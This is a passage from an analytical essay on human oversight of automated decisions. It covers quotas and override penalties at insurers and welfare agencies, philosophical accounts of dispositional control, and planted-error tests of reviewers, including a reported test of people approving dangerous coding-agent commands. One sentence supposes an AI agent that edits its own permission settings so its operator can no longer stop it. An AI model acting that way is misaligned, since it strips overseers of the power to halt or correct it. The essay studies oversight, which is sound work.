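Some employers reportedly go further and set a target for how closely staff must follow the algorithm. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth, managed nursing-home rehabilitation for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers cover older Americans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, forecast how long each patient would need to stay. The health news site STAT found that the company told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the forecast and later within 1% (Association of Health Care Journalists, *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism*, 2024). The target made no allowance for differences in patients' health. When employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's medical reviewers deferred to the algorithm. In *Denied by AI*, its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, STAT reports that employees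 who did not keep almost exactly to the forecasts risked losing their jobs.

A case manager in this position had a lot to lose by objecting and little to gain, because the medical reviewers would probably side with the forecast. The 1% margin was also tiny, less than five hours for a 20-day stay. If the target applied to the total for all of a manager's patients, 50 patients with 20-day forecasts would share ten extra days. One patient who needed another two weeks would put the manager over that limit, unless the manager sent others home early.

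Such a target also makes evidence of the algorithm's accuracy unreliable. When an insurer stops paying on the forecast date, many patients will leave on or near that date, so the forecast will appear accurate. If the developers train the next version on these stays, it will learn to predict how long the insurer paid for care, which may be shorter than the patients needed.

The company disputes this account, and told Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide to the help a patient may need. A spokesperson said the same to KFF Health News, which reported on a woman whose coverage ended over her medical team's objections, but the company did not answer detailed questions about why it ended. The company's statement may be accurate even if the reported target existed, because staff could be the ones making the decisions.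 The tool can still determine what they decide if they must match its forecasts to keep their jobs.

In a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients' representatives allege that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used the nH Predict algorithm to deny care in violation of insurance agreements, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, said the suit "has no merit", Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. A judge allowed part of the case to proceed in February 2025, according to Law360's page on *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

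In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether the company had designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgment, Law360 reported. The records could show what managers told staff to do when a patient's needs and the forecast differed, which an override rate would not. The case was still far from a verdict in August, when the plaintiffs argued in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a defence against their claim for overpaid premiums.

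### Too little time to disagree

Daily quotas can discourage overrides indirectly. Suppose Ruth's office expects 20 decisions a day. Confirming a recommendation takes her 20 minutes, but overriding one takes an hour because she has to recalculate the payment and write to the claimant. If she overrides two recommendations, she ends the day four cases short of her quota. In the model, this delay is part of c.

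Time pressure also affects p. A reviewer usually starts with no reason to doubt a particular recommendation, so she puts the chance that it is wrong at about the system's normal error rate. She can raise that estimate to 60% or 90% only by reading the file. If she has no time to read it, p stays near 1% or 2%, and she will confirm the recommendation even in an office that rewards overrides generously.

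The insurer Cigna is an extreme example. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that it had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to internal records that ProPublica reviewed, one doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month, which would have taken her 20 hours at that average speed.

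Becker's reports in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* that a former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took ten seconds. If reading a file takes two minutes, a doctor who read one file from each batch of 50 would take 13 times as long as a colleague who read none.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system, PxDx, to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the software automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also denied using the algorithm to reject claims without review, according to Formulary Watch's *What We're Reading*. Some denials may well have required no medical judgment, for instance if a claim lacked a code that the plan required, but then the doctor's approval added nothing. If a claim did require judgment, 1.2 seconds was too short for a doctor to assess it.

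Debby Day, a former medical director at Cigna, says her bosses told doctors to hurry, which the timing records alone don't show. Rucker and Armstrong report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on each decision and threatened to fire Day. According to Day, speed increasingly determined raises and bonuses. Cigna replied that it did not use the scores to track individual doctors. If Day is right, a doctor who read every file carefully would have lost income even if no manager objected to her decisions.

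Australia's Robodebt scheme imposed quotas on the employees who were supposed to catch its mistakes. Between 2016 and 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many sent them out without proper review because internal policies and performance targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. The employees had the authority to stop a wrongful notice and in principle knew enough to recognize one, but every notice they stopped to examine counted against them.

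### Reasons for only one of the answers

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants' cases officials should act on next. Officials can accept or reject each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. Drawing on these documents, its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials had to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and had more time to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that these rules, combined with large backlogs, push officials toward rubber-stamping the recommendations.

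*Decision notice* (2024), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes a Home Office reply that gives a different account. The department says that it has no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate. It adds that accepting a recommendation does not put it into effect, because an official must still enter the action in the main casework system. The ICO accepted this explanation, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents and did not test how carefully officials review recommendations.

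If the Home Office is right that accepting requires an extra step, that work may offset some of the effort of explaining a rejection. The effect of the time limits is also unclear. Officials have longer to correct a mistaken rejection, which should make rejecting less risky, but they have less time to act on doubts after accepting. The requirement to give reasons more clearly discourages rejection, though nobody outside the department can say how strongly without knowing how long an explanation takes.

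Because the rule asks officials for reasons only when they reject a recommendation, an official who studied a case for an hour before accepting may leave the same record as one who accepted it unread. In August 2025, Privacy International filed a 94-page complaint with the ICO about IPIC and another tool, according to Computer Weekly. In a statement that Privacy International published, lawyers for affected migrants said that officials sometimes accepted recommendations without giving reasons. The rule would lead to such unexplained acceptances even if every official were careful, but they leave the migrant with no reasons to check.

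### What child-welfare staff described

Screeners in Allegheny County also had to justify their disagreements, but they still overrode 34% of the child-welfare tool's "mandatory screen-in" labels in the data described earlier. After the hotline office had used the tool for nearly five years, researchers spent about 37.5 hours there observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They found, however, that some staff were holding back from disagreeing with the tool.

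Several staff felt pressure not to disagree with the score too often. At monthly meetings, an internal analytics team discussed how often staff overrode mandatory labels. The staff did not know whether the team had a maximum rate in mind, but thought they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months. One supervisor said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgment. Staff who know that their overrides are being counted can feel pressure to make fewer of them, even if managers have set no limit.

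The tool's designers wanted the written explanations to make screeners reflect before an override and report scores that looked wrong. Staff found the task tedious and rarely received a useful reply. Some replies only explained why the score was right, and several people stopped sending feedback. They believed that they now disagreed with the tool less than before. If so, the override rate could have fallen without the tool improving or screeners getting worse at spotting its errors.

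Supervisors also faced pressure in the opposite direction, from social workers who complained about having to investigate pointless cases. These workers could not see the score that had led to the investigation. One supervisor closed a case with a middling score of 13 to avoid burdening them. Closing that case did not require an override, so the analytics team's count of overrides could not have captured it.

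The visit also showed why asking people about their independence is not enough. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener decide to close a report, see a high score and recommend an investigation instead, explaining "I have to recommend it". The score was below the level that made an investigation mandatory.

A study of thirteen people in one office can't show how many decisions such pressure changes, and the researchers did not try to count them. The pressure probably matters most when risk scores are highest. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. The Allegheny staff also said they generally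 ignored middling scores, which they found hard to interpret.

### The case for making overrides harder

Making overrides easier would not always produce better decisions. Most bail judges in one study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and hiring managers who made more exceptions tended to hire people who left sooner. Easier overrides would also let reviewers reject fair recommendations in favor of their employer's interests or their own preferences. The EDPS describes experiments that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that safeguard. The participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

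Discretion can also make decisions fairer. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) found that workers' judgment reduced the racial disparities the Allegheny tool would have produced on its own. One worker set aside a parent's ten-year-old prison record because it had nothing to do with the child's present situation. An office can't tell which kind of discretion it has without some record of why people deviated.

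Requiring reviewers to give written reasons for an override creates a record that others can check. If a reviewer writes "the software counted an annual bonus as monthly pay", a supervisor can check the payslip, the developers can look for the same fault in other cases, and the claimant can see why the decision changed. A reason such as "he seemed dishonest" gives them grounds to re-examine the override. The requirement makes bad overrides harder than good ones, because a reviewer with evidence can explain her decision in a sentence. A form with 20 compulsory fields takes the same effort whether or not the reviewer has evidence, so it mostly discourages conscientious reviewers who doubt that an override is worth the trouble.

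In some jobs, people should hesitate to deviate even when the system is usually wrong. Suppose a hospital's software warns that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a nurse needs a doctor's approval to dismiss the warning. Following a false alarm means an unnecessary blood test, while dismissing a true one could kill the patient. If dismissing a true warning is 100 times as bad as following a false one, the nurse should dismiss the warning only if she is more than 99% sure that it is false. Even if 95 out of 100 warnings are false, she needs more evidence about this patient, and the doctor may be able to supply it.

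The same rule can go wrong if the hospital disciplines nurses for mistaken dismissals but never asks about unnecessary tests. A nurse may then order a blood test even when she already knows the cause of a patient's abnormal results. She avoids the risk of discipline, but the patient goes through a needless test. Drug alerts produce the opposite problem because doctors can often dismiss them with a click.

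A reviewer's threshold for overriding the algorithm should reflect the harm that each kind of mistake does to other people. If a wrongful refusal hurts a claimant as much as a wrongful payment hurts the public, a benefits officer should override once she thinks the algorithm is at least 50% likely to be wrong. A penalty that raises her threshold to 70% makes her too cautious. Raising a nurse's threshold from 70% to 99% may be justified if a mistaken override would harm patients far more than a mistaken acceptance.

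### Removing the penalty for disagreement

An office could require reasons for confirmations as well as overrides, protect reviewers who make honest mistakes, or audit confirmations to find missed errors. The table starts with the reviewer who never overrides and shows what each change might do, using assumed effect sizes.

| Change | B | L | c | She overrides if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
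| None | 2 | 10 | 4 | Never |
| Reasons for both answers | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Protection for honest mistakes | 2 | 2 | 4 | Never |
| Reasons for both answers, with protection | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Audits of confirmations | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.7 |
| All three | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.17 |

Protection alone achieves nothing here, because the paperwork still outweighs what the reviewer gains from a correct override. All three changes together would make her override whenever she saw at least a one-in-six chance of error, which is right only if a missed error does about five times as much harm as a false override. An office that adopted every remedy at full strength could therefore find that reviewers who had overridden too rarely now did so too often.

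Requiring reasons for both confirmations and overrides, known as symmetric documentation, removes the difference in paperwork while keeping the explanations for overrides. But if each explanation takes two minutes, Ruth would spend about 13 extra hours a month justifying her 396 confirmations, and might soon paste "I agree with the recommendation" into all of them. The office could instead ask her to name the document that settled the case. If she has read the file, this is quicker than writing an explanation, and it is harder to fake.

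The office could also require Ruth to give reasons in only one file in ten, chosen at random, whether she overrides or confirms. This would cut the extra work to under an hour and a half, and overriding and confirming would still take equal work in every file, but the office would lose the explanations for most of her overrides. Requiring reasons for every override and only a tenth of confirmations would keep the explanations, but overriding would again take more work than confirming in about nine files out of ten.

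A supervisor's signature raises the same issue. The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important decisions, either by reviewing the first person's decision or by judging the case independently. If only overrides go to the second person, the check catches false overrides but misses wrongful confirmations, and it further discourages disagreement with the algorithm. The office could avoid this by choosing, before anyone decides the files, which ones will get a second look.

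The EDPS also says that people can use their power to intervene only if they do not fear punishment for doing so. To protect honest mistakes, an office might promise not to discipline a reviewer for an override that proves wrong, provided she recorded evidence that made it reasonable at the time. Without that condition, the promise would also protect an officer who refuses claims from people she dislikes. The promise must also cover informal penalties, because a reviewer has little protection if she keeps her job but loses her bonus when overrides slow her down.

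Auditing the cases in which reviewers agreed with the system makes it riskier for them to accept a wrong output. The EDPS wants external auditors to examine whether people follow a system uncritically and whether their workplace encourages them to challenge it. The Home Office described narrower annual checks in its first reply to the request for information about IPIC. Those checks sample the tool's data and rules, so they can reveal a faulty rule but not an official who wrongly accepted a recommendation. An audit also has to judge decisions by some standard other than the system's own output, or it will count every disagreement as the reviewer's mistake.

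An office could check whether its staff are still suppressing doubts by having an outside researcher ask them about a random sample of files and keep individual answers from managers. Suppose reviewers tell the researcher that 60 out of 1,000 recommendations are probably wrong, but officially override only 20 of those. In the other 40 cases, they saw a likely error and let it pass, so more training in spotting errors would do little for those claimants.

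## Control that is rarely exercised

Reviewers who see errors and let them pass have less control than their formal powers suggest. A low override rate, however, can understate a reviewer's control. If the developers fixed every fault in the benefits software, Ruth would stop overriding its recommendations. She would still compare each declared income with the payslips, but her log would look the same as that of an officer who had stopped checking.

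Whether Ruth would still control the decisions depends on what control means. Exercised control means actually intervening, and she would no longer intervene. Dispositional control means being ready and able to intervene if needed, whether or not she ever does, and she would have as much of it as before. Exercised control is easier to measure. But if it were the only kind, an engineer could take away Ruth's control by improving the software, without changing anything about her or her job.

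### The driver who coasts downhill

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a well-known example of control without intervention, a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, so he never steers or brakes. Frankfurt held that the driver is still guiding the car because he is prepared to intervene and able to do so effectively.

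Frankfurt wanted to distinguish what people do from what merely happens in their bodies. Carter explains in a paper on this account that a movement can adjust to circumstances without the person guiding it, as when pupils widen in fading light. Similarly, if a second program corrected the software's errors before Ruth saw them, the office would make fewer mistakes, but not under her guidance. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, builds on Frankfurt's idea and argues that philosophers should explain action by the agent's control instead of by the action's mental causes.

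On a straight, empty hill, the car of Frankfurt's driver takes the same path as one whose driver has fallen asleep, but Frankfurt's driver is watching the road. His example shows that someone can be in control without making corrections, though not without doing anything. Ruth's reading serves the same purpose as watching the road, and it leaves traces, such as a record of the documents she opens, even in a month without overrides.

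The driver also needs brakes that work. If they had failed at the top of the hill without his noticing, he would have felt just as sure that he could stop the car. A reviewer's sincere belief that she could step in is therefore weak evidence that she could.

### Standing by until something goes wrong

Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, restates an idea he developed in 1995 to defend economic explanations of everyday life. Economists tend to assume that people pursue their own interests, yet people return phone calls out of politeness and help friends without calculating the benefit. Pettit suggests that self-interest has "virtual" control over such behaviour. It stays in the background until a habit threatens to seriously harm a person's interests, when "alarm bells" ring and she starts to think about her own advantage.

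Pettit compares this to a ball rolling in a straight line between posts. The posts affect the ball only if something pushes it off course. They explain why it would keep going straight if disturbed, which he calls resilience, but not why it is moving or why it has gone straight so far. Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, mentions another of Pettit's comparisons, a heating system that switches on only when the room is far from the target temperature.

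Ruth makes correct decisions resilient to faults in the software. She can take no credit for the recommendations that the software gets right, but if a faulty update made it misread incomes, as in the earlier example, most of her claimants would still get the right decision.

Virtual control, however, can correct only the problems that set off an alarm. Pettit lists possible triggers, such as an unusual situation, a kind of decision that went badly before, or peers who are doing better. An officer who skims each file for anything odd depends on similar signals. He would notice a cleaner with a declared income of £900,000, but probably not one whose rent the software had counted twice. In the rolling-ball analogy, his posts are so far apart that the ball can drift a long way before it touches one.

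Hindriks objects that in some of Pettit's examples the standby cause seems to have been active all along. In one, a golfer starts to consider her own interests when her club raises its fees. But people often compare fees before they join a club, so self-interest probably influenced her from the start. The same may be true of oversight. If the developers know that Ruth sends back faulty recommendations, they may test the software more thoroughly before she sees it. Her readiness to object then improves the output without producing any overrides.

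### A legislature that seldom punishes

Political scientists have argued about this kind of invisible influence for decades. Friedrich (1937), in *Constitutional Government and Politics*, included a "rule of anticipated reactions" among his basic hypotheses. Under this rule, people adjust their behaviour to the reactions they expect, so someone can influence a decision without saying or doing anything.

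In the 1970s, many critics thought that US regulatory agencies had escaped the control of Congress, because Congress seldom held oversight hearings and paid little attention to the agencies' budgets and appointments. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), replied that hearings take time and resources, so Congress saves them for agencies that get out of control. The more effective this "club behind the door" is, the less often Congress has to use it. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, similarly argues that hearings get their force from an implicit threat of further sanctions.

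Weingast and Moran acknowledged that the lack of hearings fitted both theories, and looked for evidence that could separate them. If Congress controlled the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, the FTC's choice of cases should change with the preferences of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured those preferences using a liberal campaign group's ratings of senators, which correctly predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC issues.

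Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer law, the Truth-in-Lending Act, when the subcommittee's ratings were higher, and a smaller share under older laws. After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before. From 1977 to 1979 its average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC was still pursuing many cases that the old members had encouraged. In 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings, and Congress then restricted the agency's powers. On this reading, Congress intervened most visibly when its usual agreement with the agency had ended, so a count of sanctions would have shown the most control in the years when the agency was furthest from what its overseers wanted.

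*Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran, 1983) developed the argument into a formal model. The political scientist Terry Moe criticized it in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on his article, he argued that such theories assume control and then illustrate how it might work, which shows only that control is possible. Congress might be silent because it has no control, or because it has more pressing business.

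Moe also doubted that Congress's sanctions were much of a threat. Cutting the budget of an agency that enforces a law too weakly would weaken enforcement further, new legislation is hard to pass, and the president chooses the agency's leaders. He argued that President Nixon had changed the FTC by appointing two reforming chairs in a row, and that the statistical results were spurious. Even if Congress reacted to extreme behaviour, the agency could still do as it liked within wide limits.

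Both sides can accept that a lack of intervention proves nothing about control. They disagree about whether the FTC was responding to the subcommittee or to someone else, and this is difficult to settle because senators aren't assigned to subcommittees at random. A benefits office can sometimes test for control more clearly. Suppose the law raises the income limit for a benefit on 1 April, but the developers don't update the software until a week later. During that week, the software recommends refusing everyone whose income lies between the old limit and the new one. If Ruth controls her decisions, these people will get their money anyway, while those in Daniel's pile will get it only if they telephone.

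Anticipated reactions can also discourage reviewers from overriding the software. Some Allegheny screeners, for example, felt pressure to go along with scores they doubted. A low override rate may therefore reflect managers' control over the reviewers rather than human control over the software.

### "If the output were bad, she would override it"

Dispositional control is usually expressed as a conditional: if the output were bad, the reviewer would override it. This is a claim about her catch rate, including on errors that have not happened yet. To be checkable, it must specify the type of error, because Ruth might catch nearly every misread payslip but hardly any misapplied legal rules. An officer who rejected every recommendation would also satisfy the conditional, so a second one is needed: if the output were good, she would accept it.

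Even a more precise conditional may not describe the reviewer's own power. *Dispositions and Conditionals*, a 1994 paper by the philosopher C. B. Martin, describes a live wire connected to a device that instantly cuts the power when it detects that something is about to touch the wire. The wire is live until that moment, but it would not pass a current to a conductor that touched it, which is what being live seems to mean. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if it vanishes in the circumstances that should bring it out.

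An override power can disappear in the same way. Ruth might have permission to change any recommendation, but lose it for a particular case because the software transfers the case to head office as soon as she opens the override form. An AI agent that could edit its own permission settings might similarly remove its operator's right to stop it whenever she tried. In both examples, a list of permissions printed the day before would correctly show that the person had the power.

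A masked disposition survives, but something blocks its effect. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, although it will not break if someone drops it. Ruth's power would be masked if each override needed a supervisor's signature and the signature usually arrived after the money had gone out. She would still have her permission and skill, but they would not help the claimant. A mask can also be desirable, as when a robotaxi rejects a remote agent's suggestion because a cyclist is in the way.

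*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler failure, the "pseudo-option", which only seems to give people influence. Its examples include a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the human's actions by default. The paper distinguishes pseudo-options from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line for no good reason.

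| Ruth's override power | Before she objects | When she objects | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-option | The button appears on her screen but has no effect | Nothing changes | Connecting the button |
| Finkish | She can change the recommendation | The software withdraws her permission | Making her permission permanent |
| Masked | She can change the recommendation | The money goes out before a supervisor signs | Holding the payment until someone decides |
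| Real but costly | She can change the recommendation | The change takes effect, but she misses her daily quota | Giving her credit for the extra work |

Her log would be the same in every row until she first objected.

Martin's device can also work the other way, by switching on a dead wire just before something touches it. The conditional is then true although the wire is not live. Suppose a second program detected every error and flashed a red warning on Daniel's screen, and he always obeyed it. Daniel would override any bad output, but only because of the second program. The claimant would be safe, but if the office removed the program because Daniel seemed to catch everything, it would find that he had contributed little to catching the errors.

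Philosophers use these cases to argue that having a disposition is not the same as satisfying a conditional. An office needs to know about both, because whether a claimant has any protection today depends on the conditional, while the choice between training the reviewer, repairing her tools and changing the rules around her depends on the underlying disposition.

### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used the example of a learner driving a car with dual controls to distinguish two kinds of control. The learner turns right. If she had tried to go anywhere else, her instructor would have taken over and turned right. The learner has guidance control, because she steers the car herself, but she lacks regulative control, the power to make it go somewhere else.

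Guidance control requires that the action come from the person's own "mechanism", such as habit or deliberation, and that this mechanism respond to reasons. To judge this, one keeps the mechanism fixed and considers how it would respond to different reasons. It must recognize reasons in a regular, intelligible pattern and be able to act on at least some of them.

This explains the problem with Daniel's approvals better than the plain conditional does. He can read a payslip, and if someone warned him about an error, he might find it. But his actual mechanism is a habit of clicking "confirm", and he would click it whatever the payslip showed. A test that begins with a warning may therefore measure a different mechanism from the one that operates on an ordinary day.

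However, guidance control is too weak a standard for oversight in two respects. First, Fischer and Ravizza were asking when people are morally responsible for their actions, and a mechanism that would act on a good reason in only a few possible cases can be enough for that. An office needs a reviewer who acts on good reasons most of the time. Second, a reviewer whose manager would reverse every override is in the learner's position. She may be responsible for how she decides, but she cannot protect a claimant without regulative control.

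In 1969 Frankfurt argued that someone can be responsible for an act even if another person was standing by to make sure he did it. Di Nucci argues that this example is incompatible with Frankfurt's later account of guidance. If being ready to intervene is enough to guide a car, it is hard to see why the person standing by in the earlier example has no part in what happens. In AI oversight, anyone who shows that a reviewer is ready to step in should also ask who is ready to undo what she does.

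Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), extend Fischer and Ravizza's approach from one person to a whole arrangement of people and machines. They propose two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- Tracing: someone can trace what the system does back to at least one person, among its designers or users, who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

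A driverless shuttle can satisfy the tracking condition without anyone touching the controls, for example when it slows down near a school because its designers cared about children's safety. When the benefits software misreads annual incomes, it fails the condition because it refuses people the law was meant to help. If Ruth corrects the errors, her part of the office still responds to the right reasons, even though the software does not.

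Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent. Ruth knows the benefit rules but not what the next update will do to the calculations. An engineer understands the update but doesn't know that it will make claimants lose their rent money. Their manager approves the update without understanding either the code or the rules. The tracing condition is met only if at least one of them can see both what the software will do and why it matters.

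The approach does not specify which reasons count as relevant. An insurer's program that ends payments on the cheapest defensible date responds closely to the insurer's reasons, but not to the patient's. Someone has to decide whose interests the system should serve before anyone can measure how well it tracks them.

### Four conditions for the person on duty

Sterz and colleagues start from the claim that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an individual overseer can do this effectively only if she meets four conditions.

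| Condition | What the person needs | How Ruth could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would make a relevant difference | Her overrides reach the payment system too late |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation to recognize a risk and know what to do | Her screen doesn't show the payslips |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | She is too tired to concentrate |
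| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risks, with due regard for other people's interests | She wants only to clear the backlog |

On their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so effective oversight consists of this responsibility plus fitting intentions. They illustrate the difference with a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides its recommendations whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has the necessary power, knowledge and self-control, and he may have a high override rate, but his oversight is ineffective because he does not want to protect the applicants.

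Intentions can also conflict for more ordinary reasons. A personnel manager may have to correct unfair recommendations while inviting only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if correcting the unfairness requires inviting people who look less suitable on paper.

The self-control condition depends on the task as well as the operator's willpower. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight will fail. A worker who hits the stop button when a robot is about to injure a colleague can meet the condition even if she has no time to deliberate, because she is still in control of what she does.

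Sterz and colleagues refer to Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control when explaining self-control, but they define self-control as the ability to decide on any action available in the situation and follow through with it. This definition is closer to regulative control, because the learner in the dual-control car, who can only turn right, would not meet it. The stronger definition suits oversight better, since an overseer who could only approve would not be a safeguard.

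The four conditions don't include how often a person intervenes, so all of them can hold during a year without a single override. Each is a matter of degree, and how much power or knowledge is enough depends on the job. Someone who checks an admissions tool may need only the ability to disregard its output and report the problem to the provider, while someone beside a factory robot may need a stop button.

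Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Unused control can meet this standard, just as a fire brigade reduces the expected damage even in a year without fires. But the people overseeing the system have to stay motivated when they rarely need to intervene. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Among other things, participants wanted to know what their task was and to feel that they were making a meaningful contribution.

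### When readiness fades

The main objection to dispositional control is that it may not last. Operators can lose skills they rarely use, as the evidence on falling intervention rates suggested. Each of the four conditions can also weaken. A software update can disconnect a stop button that nobody has pressed for two years. If a reviewer stops checking and nothing bad happens for some time, she may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness", which Sterz and colleagues interpret as a loss of either self-control or fitting intentions.

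The second half of the objection is that nobody may notice. Suppose the software improves until it is wrong only once in 10,000 cases. Ruth and Daniel each handle 400 cases a month, so each would see an error once every 25 months on average. The best and the worst officer could therefore have identical records for about two years at a time.

It would also take a very long time to prove that Ruth was reliable. If her catch rate were 90%, her chance of catching n errors in a row would be 0.9ⁿ. To be 95% confident that her catch rate is above 90%, the office would have to see her catch 29 errors without missing one:

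0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

That takes just over seven months at four errors a month, but about 60 years at one error every 25 months. As the software improves, the office relies more on a claim about Ruth that it cannot confirm from her ordinary work.

Unused control can still be verified. An office can test its readiness without waiting for a real emergency, as schools do with fire drills. It can press its stop button on a quiet Sunday, have reviewers decide some cases without the software, and test them with known errors. These exercises also slow the decay of control.

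The reply is weaker for some conditions than for others. The office can test a button in a minute and a reviewer's knowledge in an afternoon, but it has to test her attention at the end of an ordinary shift, when she doesn't expect it. Intentions are the hardest to test, because a reviewer who wants to clear the backlog may behave perfectly on any file she suspects is a test. Testers can also plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and the software's next fault may be of a new kind.

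### The evidence that each view demands

People who disagree about what control is should also disagree about what would prove it.

| View of control | Evidence that a reviewer or operator has it |
|---|---|
| Exercised control | Interventions that changed what happened |
| Frankfurt's guidance | Signs that the person was watching and willing to act, with controls that worked at the time |
| Virtual control | Warning signs that reliably get the person's attention, and decisions that stay correct when the system is disturbed |
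| Anticipated reactions | Outputs that change when the overseers' standards change, with other causes ruled out |
| Guidance control | Different decisions when the reasons differ but the person works in her usual way |
| Tracking and tracing | Results that follow the relevant reasons in varied circumstances, and a named person who understands the system and answers for it |
| The four conditions | Separate evidence of power, knowledge, self-control and intentions |

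The table does not list a low override rate as proof of control or as proof against it. On the dispositional views, past overrides are evidence of control but do not constitute it. If Ruth catches four errors in a month, that shows her button worked, she could recognize those errors and she was willing to correct them. It is much weaker evidence that she could find a different kind of error a year later.

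Organizations that ask the public to trust a control they rarely use face the strictest demands. A company that says its operators could stop a vehicle at any moment makes a claim about the vehicle, the operators and everyone who could overrule them. Moe's objection applies to such a company until it produces evidence from one of the lower rows, because its record of few interventions would look the same if nobody could stop the vehicle. The evidence also has to be recent. If the developers redesign Ruth's screen in June, a test from March shows only what she could do with the old one.

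## Testing reviewers with planted errors

In a planted-error test, an organization shows a reviewer outputs it knows are wrong and records whether she overrides them. This directly measures the share of errors she catches.

Suppose Ruth's office wants to know how often its officers catch misread incomes. A tester takes an old application that should succeed, changes the claimant's name and other identifying details, and attaches a recommendation to refuse it that mistakes the annual income for a monthly one. The payslips stay in the file so that the officer has a fair chance of finding the error. The tester also includes disguised old applications with correct recommendations, because otherwise an officer who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

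The office then adds the test files to the officers' ordinary work, a few at a time. It keeps decisions on these files out of the payment system, the official statistics and the data that developers use to train the software. For each file, the office records the decision, the time and how many cases the officer had already handled that day. It can then compare catch rates and false override rates between officers, between busy and quiet weeks, and between the start and end of a shift.

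*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a test like this in a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the work of 14 radiologists. They gave the cases invented names and patient numbers and blocked them from official reports. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report, the system told her that the case was a test. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing a planted case. The radiologists were looking for cancers, but the same procedure would work for reviewers looking for an AI's mistakes.

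### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it published a test of the manual approvals that the mode replaces. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic reports that 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%.

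The margin of error follows from the standard formula for a proportion:

standard error = √(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053) ≈ 1.06 percentage points

95% confidence interval = 13.6% ± 1.96 × 1.06 ≈ 11.5% to 15.7%

Chance therefore cannot explain the low result, though the interval does not cover the possibility that people behave differently in real work.

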